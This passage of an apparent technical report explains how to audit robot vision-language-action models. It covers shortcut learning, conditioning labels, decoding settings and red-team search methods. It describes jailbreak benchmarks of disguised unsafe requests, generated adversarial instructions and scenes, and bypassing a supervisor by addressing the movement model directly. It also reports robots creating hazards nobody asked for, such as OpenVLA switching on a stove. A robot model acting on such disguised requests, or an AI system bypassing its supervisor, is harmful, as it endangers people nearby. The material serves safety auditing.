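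More recent models do better when the scene changes. The model in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) succeeds in 69.7% of LIBERO-Plus runs with a moved camera and 66.0% with a different starting pose, higher than any of the ten models from 2025. With reworded instructions it succeeds in 80.1%, below the 83.6% reached by the best of those ten. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 83.9% on the same test for another new model and notes that such results don't demonstrate an understanding of every variation in language. By the logic of the first table, even 100% on reworded instructions wouldn't show that a model follows them.

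### Why a model can ignore the words

Suppose every recording from camera position A shows a robot picking up a cup, and every recording from camera position B shows it picking up a sponge. A network that uses the instruction and a network that uses only the camera position can both predict all the recorded actions, so they get the same training loss. If someone then asks for the sponge from position A, the data don't determine what the robot will do, because that instruction never occurred with that camera position. The same problem arises with a target return higher than any in the data.

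Xing, Luo and colleagues call this *shortcut learning* in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025). A model learns a shortcut when it relies on a feature that correlates with the right action in the training data but isn't what makes it right. They studied Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes that different laboratories recorded separately. Each laboratory's dataset covers few scenes and tasks, and the datasets barely overlap visually, so the background often reveals which tasks are likely.

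Three models trained on this collection showed the effect in simulation. Xing and colleagues asked them to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of the datasets. All three consistently picked up a can of cola instead, which is a task that occurs only in another dataset.

To measure how much the view reveals about the task, Xing and colleagues use normalised mutual information, which is 0 if the view reveals nothing and 1 if the view and the task determine each other. For two equally large datasets that share no tasks and no views, it equals

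4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the variety of tasks and of views within each dataset, measured as entropy in bits. If each dataset has one task and one view, C is 0 and the result is 1. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common views, each of the four entropies is 2 bits, C is 8, and the result is one third.

Even in the second case, the view reveals which dataset a scene belongs to, which rules out half the tasks. Variety within each dataset makes this clue less useful but can't remove it. The clue disappears if both datasets contain the same tasks and views in the same proportions and neither links particular tasks to particular views.

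This explains only why the network can use the scene. Xing and colleagues suggest that it prefers the scene to the words because images from different laboratories differ far more than the instructions do, and because networks tend to learn large, simple differences first.

They then tested the explanation on a real robot arm. They fine-tuned π0 on two sets of recordings, each with its own camera position, target object and instruction, and tested it with the camera positions swapped. The *shortcut degree* in the table is a human rating, from 0 to 1, of how strongly the robot tended to do the wrong task for its instruction.

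| Training data | Shortcut degree | Success rate after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate sets | 0.6 | 20% |
| Plus a third object, recorded from both positions | 0 | 75% |
| Plus artificial images of each scene from the other position | 0.15 | 55% |

The third object is the most informative case because the robot stopped choosing its task by camera position, even though the new recordings still didn't show either original object from the other position. Seeing the third object's task from both positions was enough to make camera position an unreliable clue.

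More variety can also make the problem worse. In a simulated test, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera positions from two to ten but gave each task its own position. A small vision-language-action model's success rate fell to zero on new combinations of task and position, because the position now identified the task exactly.

Fine-tuning can create this problem even in a model first trained on much broader data, as it did in π0. A customer who fine-tunes a robot model in one workplace, with one task at each table, may collect the same kind of data. Tests of how well the original model follows instructions would then not apply to the customer's version.

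These results also limit what an auditor can learn from varying the instructions. If instructions for ten different tasks all produce the same behaviour, the robot may still be capable of the other nine tasks. Xing and colleagues' robot arm had learned two tasks, and moving the camera could make it perform the second when instructing it to do so failed.

### Following instructions that go against the data

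Ai and colleagues tested whether π0.7 could overcome such habits. In its training data, the robot clears a table by putting rubbish in a bin and dishes in a tub. They asked it to do the reverse. They also asked it to move food from the microwave to the fridge, though they had only collected data of food being moved from the fridge to the microwave. Earlier models struggled with both tasks, and π0.7 did significantly better.

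The microwave task also required another model, an image generator with 14 billion parameters. Before each stage, the generator turned the instruction into a picture of how the scene should look shortly afterwards, and π0.7 received the picture as an extra input. Ai and colleagues call these pictures critical for success on this task. The generator had learned from web images and videos, so it could depict food going into a fridge even though the robot data never showed this.

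π0.7 also improved on unusual wording, such as "pick up the object I would use to eat soup", and the pictures helped there too. In six kitchens and bedrooms that were not in the training data, it followed sequences of three to six instructions much better than its predecessors.

An instruction can therefore influence the robot in several ways. A language model may first break it down into smaller steps, and the image generator may turn each step into a picture. Replacing either model could change how the robot responds to the same words, even if π0.7's weights stay the same. An auditor can also give π0.7 a picture directly, which might bring out behaviour that is hard to describe in words.

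### Asking for good or bad work

As described earlier, π\*0.6 takes a positive or negative advantage label. Amin and colleagues calculate the advantage of an action from the rewards over the next N steps and the predictions of a second network:

advantage = rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + V(oₜ₊ₙ) − V(oₜ), with n = N

The robot loses 1 point for every step it takes and many more if it fails. V(o) predicts the total reward still to come when the cameras and sensors show o. Suppose V is −400 before a movement, which means about 400 steps remain. Fifty steps later, V is −320. The advantage is −50 − 320 + 400 = 30, so the robot is 30 steps further along than expected. The action gets the positive label if the advantage exceeds the threshold for the task.

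The calculation uses what happened after the action, so a lucky action, such as a careless grip that happened to hold, can still get the positive label. When a person takes over to correct the robot, the program labels the person's actions positive without checking them.

During training, the program sometimes leaves the label out. The network therefore learns both what the recorded robots and people usually did and what they did when it went well. This makes it possible to exaggerate the difference between the two:

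π(a) ∝ π(a | no label) × (π(a | positive) / π(a | no label))ʷ

Here w is the strength of the request. With w = 0 the label has no effect, and with w = 1 the robot acts as it would with the positive label alone. Suppose that half the recorded actions in some situation were positive, and that the robot's grip was careless in 20% of those and in 60% of the negative ones. A perfectly fitted network then behaves as follows:

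| Request | Probability of a careless grip |
|---|---|
| Positive label, w = 2 | 9% |
| Positive label, w = 1 | 20% |
| No label | 40% |
| Negative label | 60% |

Leaving out the label thus produces behaviour that is average for the data, like a tilt of zero in the driving experiments, and the negative label produces worse behaviour than that. Amin and colleagues warn that a very high w can push the robot towards extreme, aggressive movements.

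The speed label in π0.7 is the length of the episode. By default, users request a length shorter than about 85% of the recorded ones, along with the highest quality and no mistakes. Ai and colleagues sometimes also strengthen the request. They define strength differently, so their values of 1.3 to 2.2 correspond to a w of 2.3 to 3.2 here.

The π0.7 paper tests versions of the model trained without labels, but doesn't test removing the labels from the finished model. The versions without labels did worse on every task in the comparison, mostly because they completed fewer tasks per hour. In a laundry test, adding lower-quality recordings could make a model trained without labels worse, while a model trained with them kept improving. A perfectly fitted network would give the same action probabilities whether the labels were left out during training or only at run time. The comparison is therefore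 some evidence that π0.7 would do worse if an operator forgot the labels.

Neither paper's main text reports deliberately prompting the robot with the negative label, a quality of 1 or a mistake. Bayes' rule predicts that such prompts would produce worse behaviour, but not which kind. A human annotator might mark a mistake because the robot failed to grasp a cup or because it did the wrong step, so asking for a mistake could produce either. The network could also partly ignore the labels. If most of the poor recordings came from one room, it could learn to recognise poor work by the room instead of the label.

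The advantage and quality labels have one clear safety benefit over a numeric target return, because every value a user can enter occurs in training. Nobody can accidentally ask for a higher quality than any in the data. Some combinations may still be rare, such as the highest quality on a task that the recorded robots always did badly. The requested length is more like a target return, because a user can ask for 500 steps when no recorded episode took fewer than 5,000. The labels are less precise than a target return. A sweep of the quality score has only five points, and the same score can cover very different kinds of poor work.

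### Hazardous requests

A model trained only to imitate recorded actions has no built-in reason to refuse a request. It can refuse only if its training includes examples of refusing, such as a robot staying still. Otherwise, another part of the system has to stop it. A robot that ignores a dangerous instruction and does its usual task may look safe, but it hasn't recognised the danger.

Better instruction-following removes this accidental protection. Asking π0.7 to put dishes in the rubbish is a useful test of whether it follows instructions that contradict its training data, and most users are better off with a robot that passes. But such a robot may also carry out more requests that are dangerous.

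In Google DeepMind's system, an *embodied reasoning* model interprets the instruction and camera images and plans what to do, while a separate vision-language-action model generates the movements (UA.News, *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*). *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presented one such reasoning model in July. The newer system uses Gemini 4 Argon, a general language model, to supervise the robot.

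The company tested this arrangement with ASIMOV-Jailbreak, an open set of about 1,500 prompts that disguise unsafe requests in dozens of scenes. It is named after ASIMOV, a set of robot safety tests the company published in March 2025. According to Infobae, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of the attempts and Gemini Robotics ER 2 resisted 82%. UA.News gives 98.8% and 73.5%. The difference may come from different scoring or different parts of the benchmark, but both reports show a large improvement. If the 98.8% figure covers all 1,500 prompts, about 18 of them still worked on Argon.

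These scores measure the supervisor, not the model that moves the robot. Someone who can send instructions directly to the movement model would bypass the supervisor, so an auditor needs to test the movement model both with the supervisor and alone.

A robot can also cause harm when following a harmless instruction. The robot that picked up soup instead of salad dressing might have picked up bleach if a bottle had been there. A filter that checks only the instruction would not catch this, but a supervisor that also checks the camera images might. Gemini Robotics 2.5 includes a method that checks the robot's reasoning for hazards while it works. Infobae reports that this increased the rate of safely completed tasks by 33% with obstacles nearby and by 43% with people nearby. Without the original rates, we can't tell how often the robot still acts unsafely.

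## How much of the observed behaviour depends on how actions are sampled?

Two robots with the same weights and instruction can behave differently if their operators choose different settings for *decoding*, the step that turns a network's output into one action. The output is usually a set of probabilities or the result of a calculation that starts from random numbers, and a separate program decodes it. Operators can change the decoding settings without any training, and the settings don't appear in the prompt.

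### Greedy choice, temperature and truncation

*Greedy* decoding always takes the most likely action. Sampling draws an action at random from the predicted probabilities, and a setting called *temperature*, T, controls how random the draw is:

probability of action a at temperature T = p(a)^(1/T) / Σ p(b)^(1/T)

Here p is the network's prediction, and the sum runs over all actions b. A temperature of 1 leaves the prediction unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the likely actions, and higher temperatures shift it towards the unlikely ones.

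Suppose a harmful action has a probability of 0.1% at each of the 1,000 steps in an episode, and a single ordinary action has the other 99.9%. At temperature 1, the chance of at least one harmful action over the episode is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling them, so the chance of the harmful action falls to one in a million per step. A temperature of 2 takes their square roots instead, and the chance rises to 3.1% per step. The table shows the share of episodes that contain the harmful action. In the last column, 100 equally likely ordinary actions share the 99.9%.

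| Decoding | One ordinary action | 100 ordinary actions |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | 0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| Temperature 1 | 63% | 63% |
| Temperature 2 | Almost 100% | 96% |

A low temperature suppresses harmful actions much less in the last column, because each ordinary action is also fairly unlikely. The temperature alone therefore doesn't determine how rare a harmful action becomes.

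Truncated sampling deletes the least likely actions before the draw. The program may keep either a fixed number of the most likely actions or just enough of them to make up, say, 99% of the probability. In both versions of the example, the 99% rule would remove the harmful action.

Greedy decoding isn't safer in general, though. If a harmful action has a probability of 51% at some decision, a greedy agent takes it in every run and a sampling agent in about half. For example, the delivery robot always entered the forbidden room when its target was −3.

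In robot tests, the choice between greedy decoding and mild sampling sometimes makes little difference to success rates. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Verifier-free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models*, fine-tuned π0-FAST on 24 simulated kitchen tasks. The model succeeded in 42.7% of runs with greedy decoding and 43.8% at a temperature of 0.5, a gap small enough to be chance. On the eight pick-and-place tasks, greedy decoding did slightly better, at 28.5% against 27.6%. Jang and colleagues observe that fine-tuned models often memorise the expert's movements, so they concentrate probability on a few actions and repeated samples are nearly the same. A model with more spread-out predictions would probably respond more strongly to temperature. The two settings could also differ in rare events even when their success rates are similar.

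Randomness can matter more when an agent keeps learning. *Online Decision Transformer* (2022) compares a version of Decision Transformer that samples its actions with a deterministic one. As both trained on new experience, the deterministic version began to get worse after 600,000 steps. The two networks were trained separately, so the result concerns how randomness affects learning, not how one trained network would behave under two decoding rules.

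### Beam search over whole plans

An action often consists of several tokens, and choosing the most likely token at each step (*greedy decoding*) doesn't always produce the most likely sequence. Suppose the first token is A with a probability of 60% or B with 40%. Three equally likely tokens can follow A, so each sequence that starts with A has a probability of 20%. After B, one token has a probability of 90%, which gives that sequence a probability of 36%. Greedy decoding picks A and misses the more likely sequence. *Beam search* keeps several partial sequences, extends each of them and discards all but the most likely. With two sequences in the beam, it finds the 36% sequence.

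Janner, Li and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, used beam search to plan. Their Trajectory Transformer predicts states and rewards as well as actions, so it can generate an imagined future. If the search keeps the most likely futures, the agent imitates its data. If it keeps those with the highest predicted reward, the same network becomes a planner:

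1. The model generates possible next steps, each with an action, a state, a reward and an estimated return-to-go. The program draws actions from the most likely 20% of action tokens and always takes the most likely state tokens.
2. The program keeps the 256 partial plans with the highest predicted reward so far plus estimated return-to-go.
3. It extends the plans to 15 steps.
4. It executes the first action of the best plan, observes the result and starts again.

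On nine D4RL locomotion datasets, the planner averaged a score of 78.9, compared with 74.7 for Decision Transformer and 47.7 for behaviour cloning. Janner and colleagues tested the search used for imitation on data from expert policies, where it matched or slightly exceeded the expert's return in two tasks. Because the two searches were tested on different data, these results don't show how much the choice of search changes the behaviour of a single trained network.

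Villaflor and colleagues compared two search settings for Trajectory Transformer in a driving simulation where the leading car sometimes brakes hard. With the default settings, the agent never crashed and had an average return of 58.8, about the same as behaviour cloning. When they relaxed the filter that removes unlikely plans, the average return rose to 67.3, but the agent crashed in 8.3% of runs. Since the leading car brakes in only half the runs, that is about one crash for every six runs in which it brakes.

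The crashes happened because the search selected among predicted futures as if the agent also controlled the other car. It picked one in which both cars kept going at full speed. Villaflor and colleagues avoided this by training separate models of the driver and the traffic, and choosing the plan with the best worst-case predicted outcome. That agent averaged 78.5 without a crash.

Janner and colleagues note that in many environments one can shorten the plans and keep fewer of them without affecting performance. This makes planning faster, but the agent can behave differently even when its return is the same.

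### One averaged action

Decision Transformer avoids random sampling for continuous actions, because it outputs a single number for each joint or control. But training with squared error makes it average distinct behaviours, as noted earlier, and the average can be dangerous. Suppose half the recorded drivers pass an obstacle on the left, with a steering value of −1, and half pass it on the right, with +1. If the network outputs a, its average squared error is

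½(a + 1)² + ½(a − 1)² = a² + 1

The error is smallest when a is 0, which means driving straight at the obstacle. No recorded driver did this, and changing the temperature can't help because the network produces only one output.

*Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models* (Pearce, Rashid and colleagues, 2023) shows the same effect with a simulated claw machine. When there are several toys to grab, a network trained with squared error may aim at the empty space between them. Dividing each direction of movement into numbered bins may not solve the problem. If one toy is at the front left and the other at the back right, a program that draws the two coordinates independently misses both toys half the time. Gato avoids this by choosing each token based on the tokens before it.

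The averaging problem may be less serious in practice than the example suggests. A robot observes its surroundings again after each movement, and once it has drifted slightly to one side, the recorded drivers in that position mostly continued on that side. Pearce and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm in a kitchen, using 566 demonstrations of people completing four tasks in varying orders. A transformer trained with squared error still completed four tasks in 69% of runs, while a *diffusion policy*, which can represent several distinct actions, did so in 77%.

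*Much Ado About Noising* (2025) goes further and attributes the success of such policies to their step-by-step computation, combined with a suitable amount of randomness in training, rather than to capturing distinct behaviours. It reports that a simple two-step policy trained by regression does about as well. This is good evidence about success rates on common benchmarks, but a success rate can't show whether a policy ever passes an obstacle on the right.

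### Random starting noise

Diffusion policies refine random numbers into actions, as flow policies such as π0 do. *ScaleVLA* (2026), which describes a robot model with 552 billion parameters, gives the usual recipe for flow policies. During training, the program mixes noise with a recorded action:

mixture = (1 − τ) × noise + τ × action

The variable τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (pure action), and the network learns to predict action − noise. At run time, the program draws fresh noise and moves it in the predicted direction over a few steps (four in ScaleVLA).

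For a perfectly fitted network in the obstacle example, positive noise leads to steering right and negative noise to steering left, so each draw settles on one side. But the steering value depends on the number of steps, as the table shows for noise of 0.5.

| Number of steps | Steering value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 1.00 |

At the first sampling step, the network has only noise, which contains no information about which side a driver chose. Its best prediction therefore points towards the average action, and a program that takes just one step outputs that average. The agent then drives at the obstacle, even though its weights represent both safe routes.

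*AdaVLA* (2026) reports that π0.5's ten refinement steps took 58% of its total computing time on a small onboard computer, which gives operators a practical reason to use fewer. Steps that don't produce actions can also affect how well a robot performs. In *Dual-Stream Diffusion for World-Model Augmented Vision-Language-Action Model* (2025), a model predicts future images alongside its actions. Raising the number of image steps from 4 to 64 mostly improved performance, although the number of action steps stayed at 4.

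In flow policies and some diffusion policies, the same noise and observation always give the same action. Other diffusion policies add new noise at each step. If the starting noise determines the action, someone who chooses the noise can steer the robot. Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small separate network to choose it. Their method, DSRL, learns from rewards which noise leads to success, without changing the robot model's weights. The table compares success with ordinary random noise and with learned noise.

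| Task | Random noise | Learned noise |
|---|---|---|
| Put a cube in a bowl (real robot) | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Turn on a toaster (real robot, π0) | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Put a spoon on a plate (real robot, π0) | 15 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| OGBench "scene" task (simulated) | 0% | 88% |
| OGBench 3×3 puzzle (simulated) | 0% | 0% |

The fourth row is the most important for an audit. Someone who ran that policy with ordinary noise would have concluded that it couldn't do the task, although it could produce the necessary movements without any change to its weights. The last row shows that the method has limits, but not why. The policy may have been unable to produce the right movements, or the search may have failed to find the right noise.

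Steering also gets harder as the noise gains dimensions. π0 outputs 50 actions of 32 numbers each, so its noise has 1,600 dimensions. According to *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026), DSRL fails when applied directly to such large models, so it has to repeat the same noise across all the actions, unlike the noise used in training. The paper's simpler method finds one noise vector that improves the robot's performance and uses it for every observation.

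Pearce and colleagues changed the sampling procedure instead. They used the same trained diffusion policies in the kitchen in three ways:

- Ordinary sampling completed four tasks in 77% of runs.
- Running extra refinement steps at the end raised this to 88%.
- Drawing several actions and taking one from the most crowded region gave 89%.

The last method scored best but seemed to favour fewer task orders than people had used. By contrast, strong *guidance*, which exaggerates the influence of the observation on the action, made a separately trained policy less capable and its behaviour more unusual. Its completion rate fell from 63% to 8%, and the share of its runs that began with the bottom burner rose from 7% to 25%, compared with 10% for the human demonstrators.

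A policy that generates actions from random noise can still miss some demonstrated behaviours. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) reports that ordinary diffusion policies completely lost some of the behaviours in tasks with four demonstrated ways to act. Changing how noise was paired with actions during training restored all four, but success fell from 100% to 93% in one task and from 87% to 73% in another, mainly because the restored behaviours failed more often. Selecting the policy with the higher success rate in those two tasks would therefore favour the one with fewer behaviours.

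### Choosing among several candidates

An operator can also draw many actions and have a second program, a *verifier*, choose one. In *RoboMonkey*, Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025) added such a program to OpenVLA:

1. OpenVLA proposes five actions at a temperature of 1.
2. The program takes a majority vote on whether to open or close the gripper, and fits a normal distribution to the five movements.
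3. It draws 16 candidates from that distribution.
4. A vision-language model scores the candidates, and the robot performs the best one.

The verifier was trained on 20 million artificial comparisons to rate actions higher when they were closer to those of the human demonstrators. On four unfamiliar real-world tasks, with ten attempts at each, it raised the success rate from 35% to 60%. An earlier verifier, V-GPS, lowered it to 30%. In another test, V-GPS chose worse actions when choosing among more than eight candidates, because a larger set was more likely to include a bad action that V-GPS rated too highly.

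Step 2 could bring back the averaging problem. If some proposals pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a normal distribution fitted to both is centred straight ahead, and the verifier has to reject the candidates in the middle.

A verifier that picks one action from several samples can make rare actions more or less common. If a harmful action has a probability of 0.1% per draw, a set of 16 independent draws contains it about 1.6% of the time. A verifier that scores this action highest would raise its frequency about sixteenfold, while one that scores it lowest would almost eliminate it. In the extreme case, the original model hardly matters. Kwok and colleagues found that a perfect verifier choosing from more than 100 random actions would come closer to the human's action than OpenVLA does with greedy choice. Testing the robot model without its verifier therefore reveals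 little about how the combined system will behave.

Jang and colleagues selected actions without a separate verifier. They sampled four actions, compared the model's predictions with and without the instruction, and preferred the action for which these differed most. This raised success on the 24 kitchen tasks to 48.1%, from 43.8% with a single sample. Success didn't rise steadily with more samples, and was 46.1% with 16 and 48.4% with 64. On a set of pick-and-place tasks, removing the robot's joint readings for the comparison worked better than removing the instruction. Jang and colleagues attribute this to the model having memorised what to do without the instruction.

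### Action chunks, context length and seeds

When a robot model outputs a chunk of actions, the operator decides how many the robot carries out before the model receives a new observation. ScaleVLA's program executes the whole chunk in order. The model in *InstructVLA* (2025) predicts 16 actions, but in its speed tests the robot performed only one before the model predicted again.

The number of actions a robot completes before predicting again determines how often it makes a random draw. Over 1,000 steps, a robot that completes chunks of 50 actions makes 20 draws, while one that predicts again after every action makes 1,000. If each draw has a 0.1% chance of starting something harmful, the risk per episode is 2% for the first robot and 63% for the second. Frequent draws can also make a robot waver between left and right. But a robot that completes a long chunk can't react if a person steps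 in front of it halfway through.

Computer speed matters for a similar reason, since the scene may change while the model is calculating. In simulated tests reported in *RAVEL* (2026), delays between the camera image and the action lowered a robot model's success rate from 98.25% to 92.50%. A version trained to account for the delay stayed between 95.00% and 97.25%.

Context length limits which past events can affect an action. *Decision Transformer as a Foundation Model for Partially Observable Continuous Control* (2024) points out that a transformer can fit a demonstrator whose actions depend only on steps within the transformer's context. If a demonstrator stops because of a warning light that turned off 30 steps earlier, an agent with a 20-step context has no information about the warning unless the recent steps still reflect it. Short tests can miss such failures because they end while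 the warning is still in the context.

A *random seed* is the number that starts a program's random draws. The seed used in training affects the weights, and the seed used at run time affects the noise, the sampled actions and often the starting scene. Janner and colleagues accounted for both by training five models and running each three times. In Villaflor and colleagues' test of the more aggressive search, the success rate had a standard deviation of 5.8 points across training seeds, so a single trained model could have looked noticeably safer or more dangerous than the average. Fixing the run-time seed helps someone repeat a particular run, but that run shows only one of the many things the agent might do.

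### Reporting a behavioural finding

For someone else to reproduce a finding, the report has to describe the whole system that chose the actions. Besides the exact weights, prompt and scene, it should state:

- the decoding rule and its numbers, such as the temperature, truncation, beam width and length of plans;
- for diffusion and flow policies, the number of refinement steps, the source of the noise and any guidance;
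- any verifier or value estimate, with its version and the number of candidates;
- the number of actions predicted and executed in each chunk, and the delay before they begin;
- the context length, and whether the program clears the context between episodes;
- the seeds, the number of runs and the result of every setting tried.

The last item matters because people often adjust settings after seeing the results. In their simulated tests, Kwok and colleagues tried several combinations of sample counts and reported the best one for each task. An operator who uses one combination for every task may get lower success rates. In a safety test, reporting only the best combination would hide the settings that caused the most harm.

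An auditor who tests an agent at one temperature and has access to the predicted probabilities can calculate how likely each action would be at another temperature, as in the first table. This works only for a single decision, because a different action leads to a different situation. A greedy robot might stay in the middle of a corridor throughout the test, while the same robot at temperature 1 sometimes drifts towards the wall. If the harmful action has a probability of 5% near the wall, the 0.1% measured in the middle greatly understates the risk, and the greedy test contains no data from near the wall to correct the estimate.

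The network may also depend on how it is run. In *RAVEL*, each new prediction updates a moving queue of actions instead of producing a separate chunk. The robot performed poorly when π0.5 was run this way without retraining. Matching the training noise to the new procedure wasn't enough. The network also had to be trained on shifted sequences of actions and given information about their timing.

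## How can an auditor search prompts, targets and scenes for unwanted behaviour?

An auditor who varies one input at a time can miss behaviour that appears only when two inputs are combined. For example, Liu and colleagues' agent trained without artificial examples broke its cost limit only when the target return was also high. Prompts, targets, scenes and decoding settings combine into too many cases to run, so an auditor needs a way to choose which ones to test.

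### Grids and random samples

The simplest method is a grid. The auditor lists values for each factor and runs the agent on every combination. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, did this with a real robot arm controlled by a fine-tuned π0. They tested combinations of 121 object positions, three table heights and three camera positions on three tasks. Excluding physically impossible combinations left 2,331, which took roughly 39 hours to run at about a minute each.

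A grid shows where an agent does badly and whether factors interact. Here the effects roughly added up: changing the camera position and the table height together lowered performance by about the sum of the two separate losses. But these results are averages over many object positions, and could hide a few where a combination has an unexpected effect.

Grids grow quickly, and six factors with five values each already give 15,625 combinations. A grid also misses behaviour that occurs only between the listed values. Random sampling lets the auditor fix the number of runs in advance and gives a fair estimate of how often the agent fails in the scenes sampled, but most of the runs test ordinary cases.

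### Covering every pair of values

A *covering array* is a set of tests, smaller than the full set of combinations, in which every pair of values from different factors occurs at least once. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) shows that nine tests can cover all the pairs for two factors with three values each and two factors with two values each, which have 36 combinations. The tests can still miss a behaviour that needs three particular values at once.

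The guarantee depends on how the auditor divides the inputs into factors. *M³-Test* (2026) gives the example of a model that receives an altered image and an altered text. If each alteration is one factor, covering all pairs means testing every altered image with every altered text. Splitting each alteration into a type and a strength allows fewer tests but leaves some combinations of image and text untested.

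In *OGAM*, Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026) used pairwise coverage to generate instructions for four robot models in a simulated kitchen. They combined phrases such as "put … on …" with the objects in the scene to get 234 candidates, then reduced these to 90, of which three were standard benchmark tasks and 87 were new. A language model judged 24 of the new instructions feasible, 62 infeasible and one hazardous, and a human reviewer agreed with 74 of these judgements.

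All four models could do the ten standard tasks, but none completed any of the 24 feasible instructions. OpenVLA instead carried out or visibly attempted a task from its training in 43 of the 87 runs. In 13 runs it created a hazard that nobody had asked for. For example, when told to put the rack in the stove, it switched the stove on and left it unattended. The test used one scene with fixed object positions, so it didn't cover how instructions and layouts interact.

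### Letting earlier results choose the next test

Grids and covering arrays fix all the tests in advance. *Bayesian optimisation* uses the results so far to choose the next one. It can use the same Gaussian processes as Wachi and colleagues' search for safe targets, but look for bad settings instead:

1. The auditor runs the agent on a few dozen random settings and scores each run.
2. The program fits a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted score μ and an uncertainty σ for every untested setting.
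3. It picks the setting with the lowest value of μ − 2σ, runs the agent there and updates the model.
4. It repeats the last step until the budget runs out.

Suppose the model predicts a score (μ) of 60 with an uncertainty (σ) of 5 for one setting, and a score of 80 with an uncertainty of 25 for another. Then μ − 2σ is 50 for the first and 30 for the second, so the program tests the second setting next, since it might turn out much worse despite its higher predicted score.

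Liao and colleagues wanted to map the robot's performance rather than list its failures, so they tried a related method that picks the most informative settings to test. With a budget of 100 trials, it typically needed 20 to 40 fewer trials than random testing to reach the same accuracy.

Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *FATE-VLA*, searched for failures directly. One version of their method trains a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, to predict the probability of failure from the objects in a scene and their positions. The program then runs the candidate scene with the highest value of

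α × probability of failure + (1 − α) × distance from earlier scenes

with the distance scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weight α rises during the search from near 0 to 0.85. A scene with a 90% predicted chance of failure and a distance of 0.1 scores 0.26 when α is 0.2, well below the 0.82 of a scene with a 50% chance and a distance of 0.9. When α reaches 0.85, the first scene wins by 0.78 to 0.56. The search thus explores first and concentrates on likely failures later.

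In a simulated task of picking up one of seven objects, the robot model GR00T N1.6 succeeded in 64.4% of the scenes from a simpler search and 34.7% of those from the new method. The second figure reflects how well the new method found difficult scenes, not how often the robot would fail in use.

Such methods need failures to cluster. If the agent misbehaves at one isolated setting and does well at all nearby settings, the model will predict success there and the program may never test it.

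### Instructions written by a language model

Instructions have no natural grid. Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, had GPT-4o write them. It received a picture of the scene and a short description of a task the robot had been trained to do, and the search went as follows:

1. GPT-4o wrote five sets of instructions for the task.
2. The program kept the set whose instructions differed most from each other.
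3. The robot tried each instruction in simulation.
4. The program added the instructions that failed to the next request as examples.

On the CALVIN benchmark, the success rate of the robot model 3D-Diffuser fell from about 90% with the original instructions to 53% with the generated ones. On RLBench, another benchmark, it fell from 79% to 3%. OpenVLA picked up a drinks can in 76.0% of runs with the original instruction and in 30.8% with the generated ones, even without step 4. Instructions found with 3D-Diffuser also lowered the success rate of a second model, GR-1, so an auditor may be able to reuse them.

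Some recorded failures are due to the instruction rather than the robot. GPT-4o was supposed to write only feasible descriptions of the task, but the program didn't check them. One of the hardest instructions listed for pushing an object into a drawer was "Start by identifying the drawer and open it fully," and a robot that did this would be counted as having failed.

The safety results are more worrying, though Karnik and colleagues give examples rather than rates. They asked GPT-4o for harmless instructions that should lead the robot to move objects gently or not at all. One instruction was to rotate a blue object by 10 degrees and keep it in place, but the robot knocked objects off the table.

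### Searching for variety as well as failure

A search that rewards only failure can return the same failure hundreds of times. *Quality-diversity* search avoids this with an archive divided into cells, each for a different kind of case. The program takes a case from the archive, changes it and runs the agent. If the new case belongs in an empty cell, or scores higher than the one already in its cell, the program stores it. The program therefore keeps a mild case if its cell is otherwise empty, and changing that case later may produce a severe one.

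In *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation for Robust Robot Policies*, Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026) sorted instructions into eight cells by style, such as slang, rare words and step-by-step orders. On LIBERO, their instructions filled 97% of the cells, compared with 33% for Embodied Red Teaming. That comparison favours their method, because no other method aimed at those eight styles. More independent evidence comes from 40 participants, who on average ranked their method's instructions as the most human-like.

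The score in each cell was p(1 − p), where p is the robot's success rate. The score is highest when the robot succeeds half the time and zero when it always fails, which discourages instructions that no robot could follow. But the program would also discard an ordinary request that makes the robot do something dangerous every time.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, kept the instruction fixed and varied 25 numbers describing the scene, including object positions, lighting and the camera. They allowed 3,200 runs per robot model, with four runs in each of 800 scenes. π0.5 succeeded in 98.4% of runs in the standard scenes. The table shows how two models did in the difficult scenes that each method found.

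| Search method | π0.5 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes near the standard scene | 77.4% | 29.2% |
| Search for failures only | 55.0% | 27.9% |
| Quality-diversity search | 38.0% | 54.8% |

Quality-diversity search found the hardest scenes for π0.5 but the easiest for π0-FAST. For all three models tested, it found scenes that looked more different from each other.

Two design choices make this version less suitable for a safety audit. It gives a score of zero to any scene in which all four runs fail, because the researchers wanted successful runs as training data. A scene in which the robot fails 90% of the time therefore has a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of scoring zero. It also defines cells by the network's activations at the start of a run, which requires access to the model's internals and doesn't record what the robot goes on to do. An auditor would do better to define cells by behaviour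 and score scenes by harm.

### Estimating how often rare failures happen

These searches choose unusual cases on purpose, so they don't measure how often an agent fails in normal use. Ordinary sampling does, but it needs many runs when failures are rare. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a robot policy that fails in 3.6 of every 10,000 runs, so it takes on average about 2,800 runs to see one failure and 280,000 to see a hundred.

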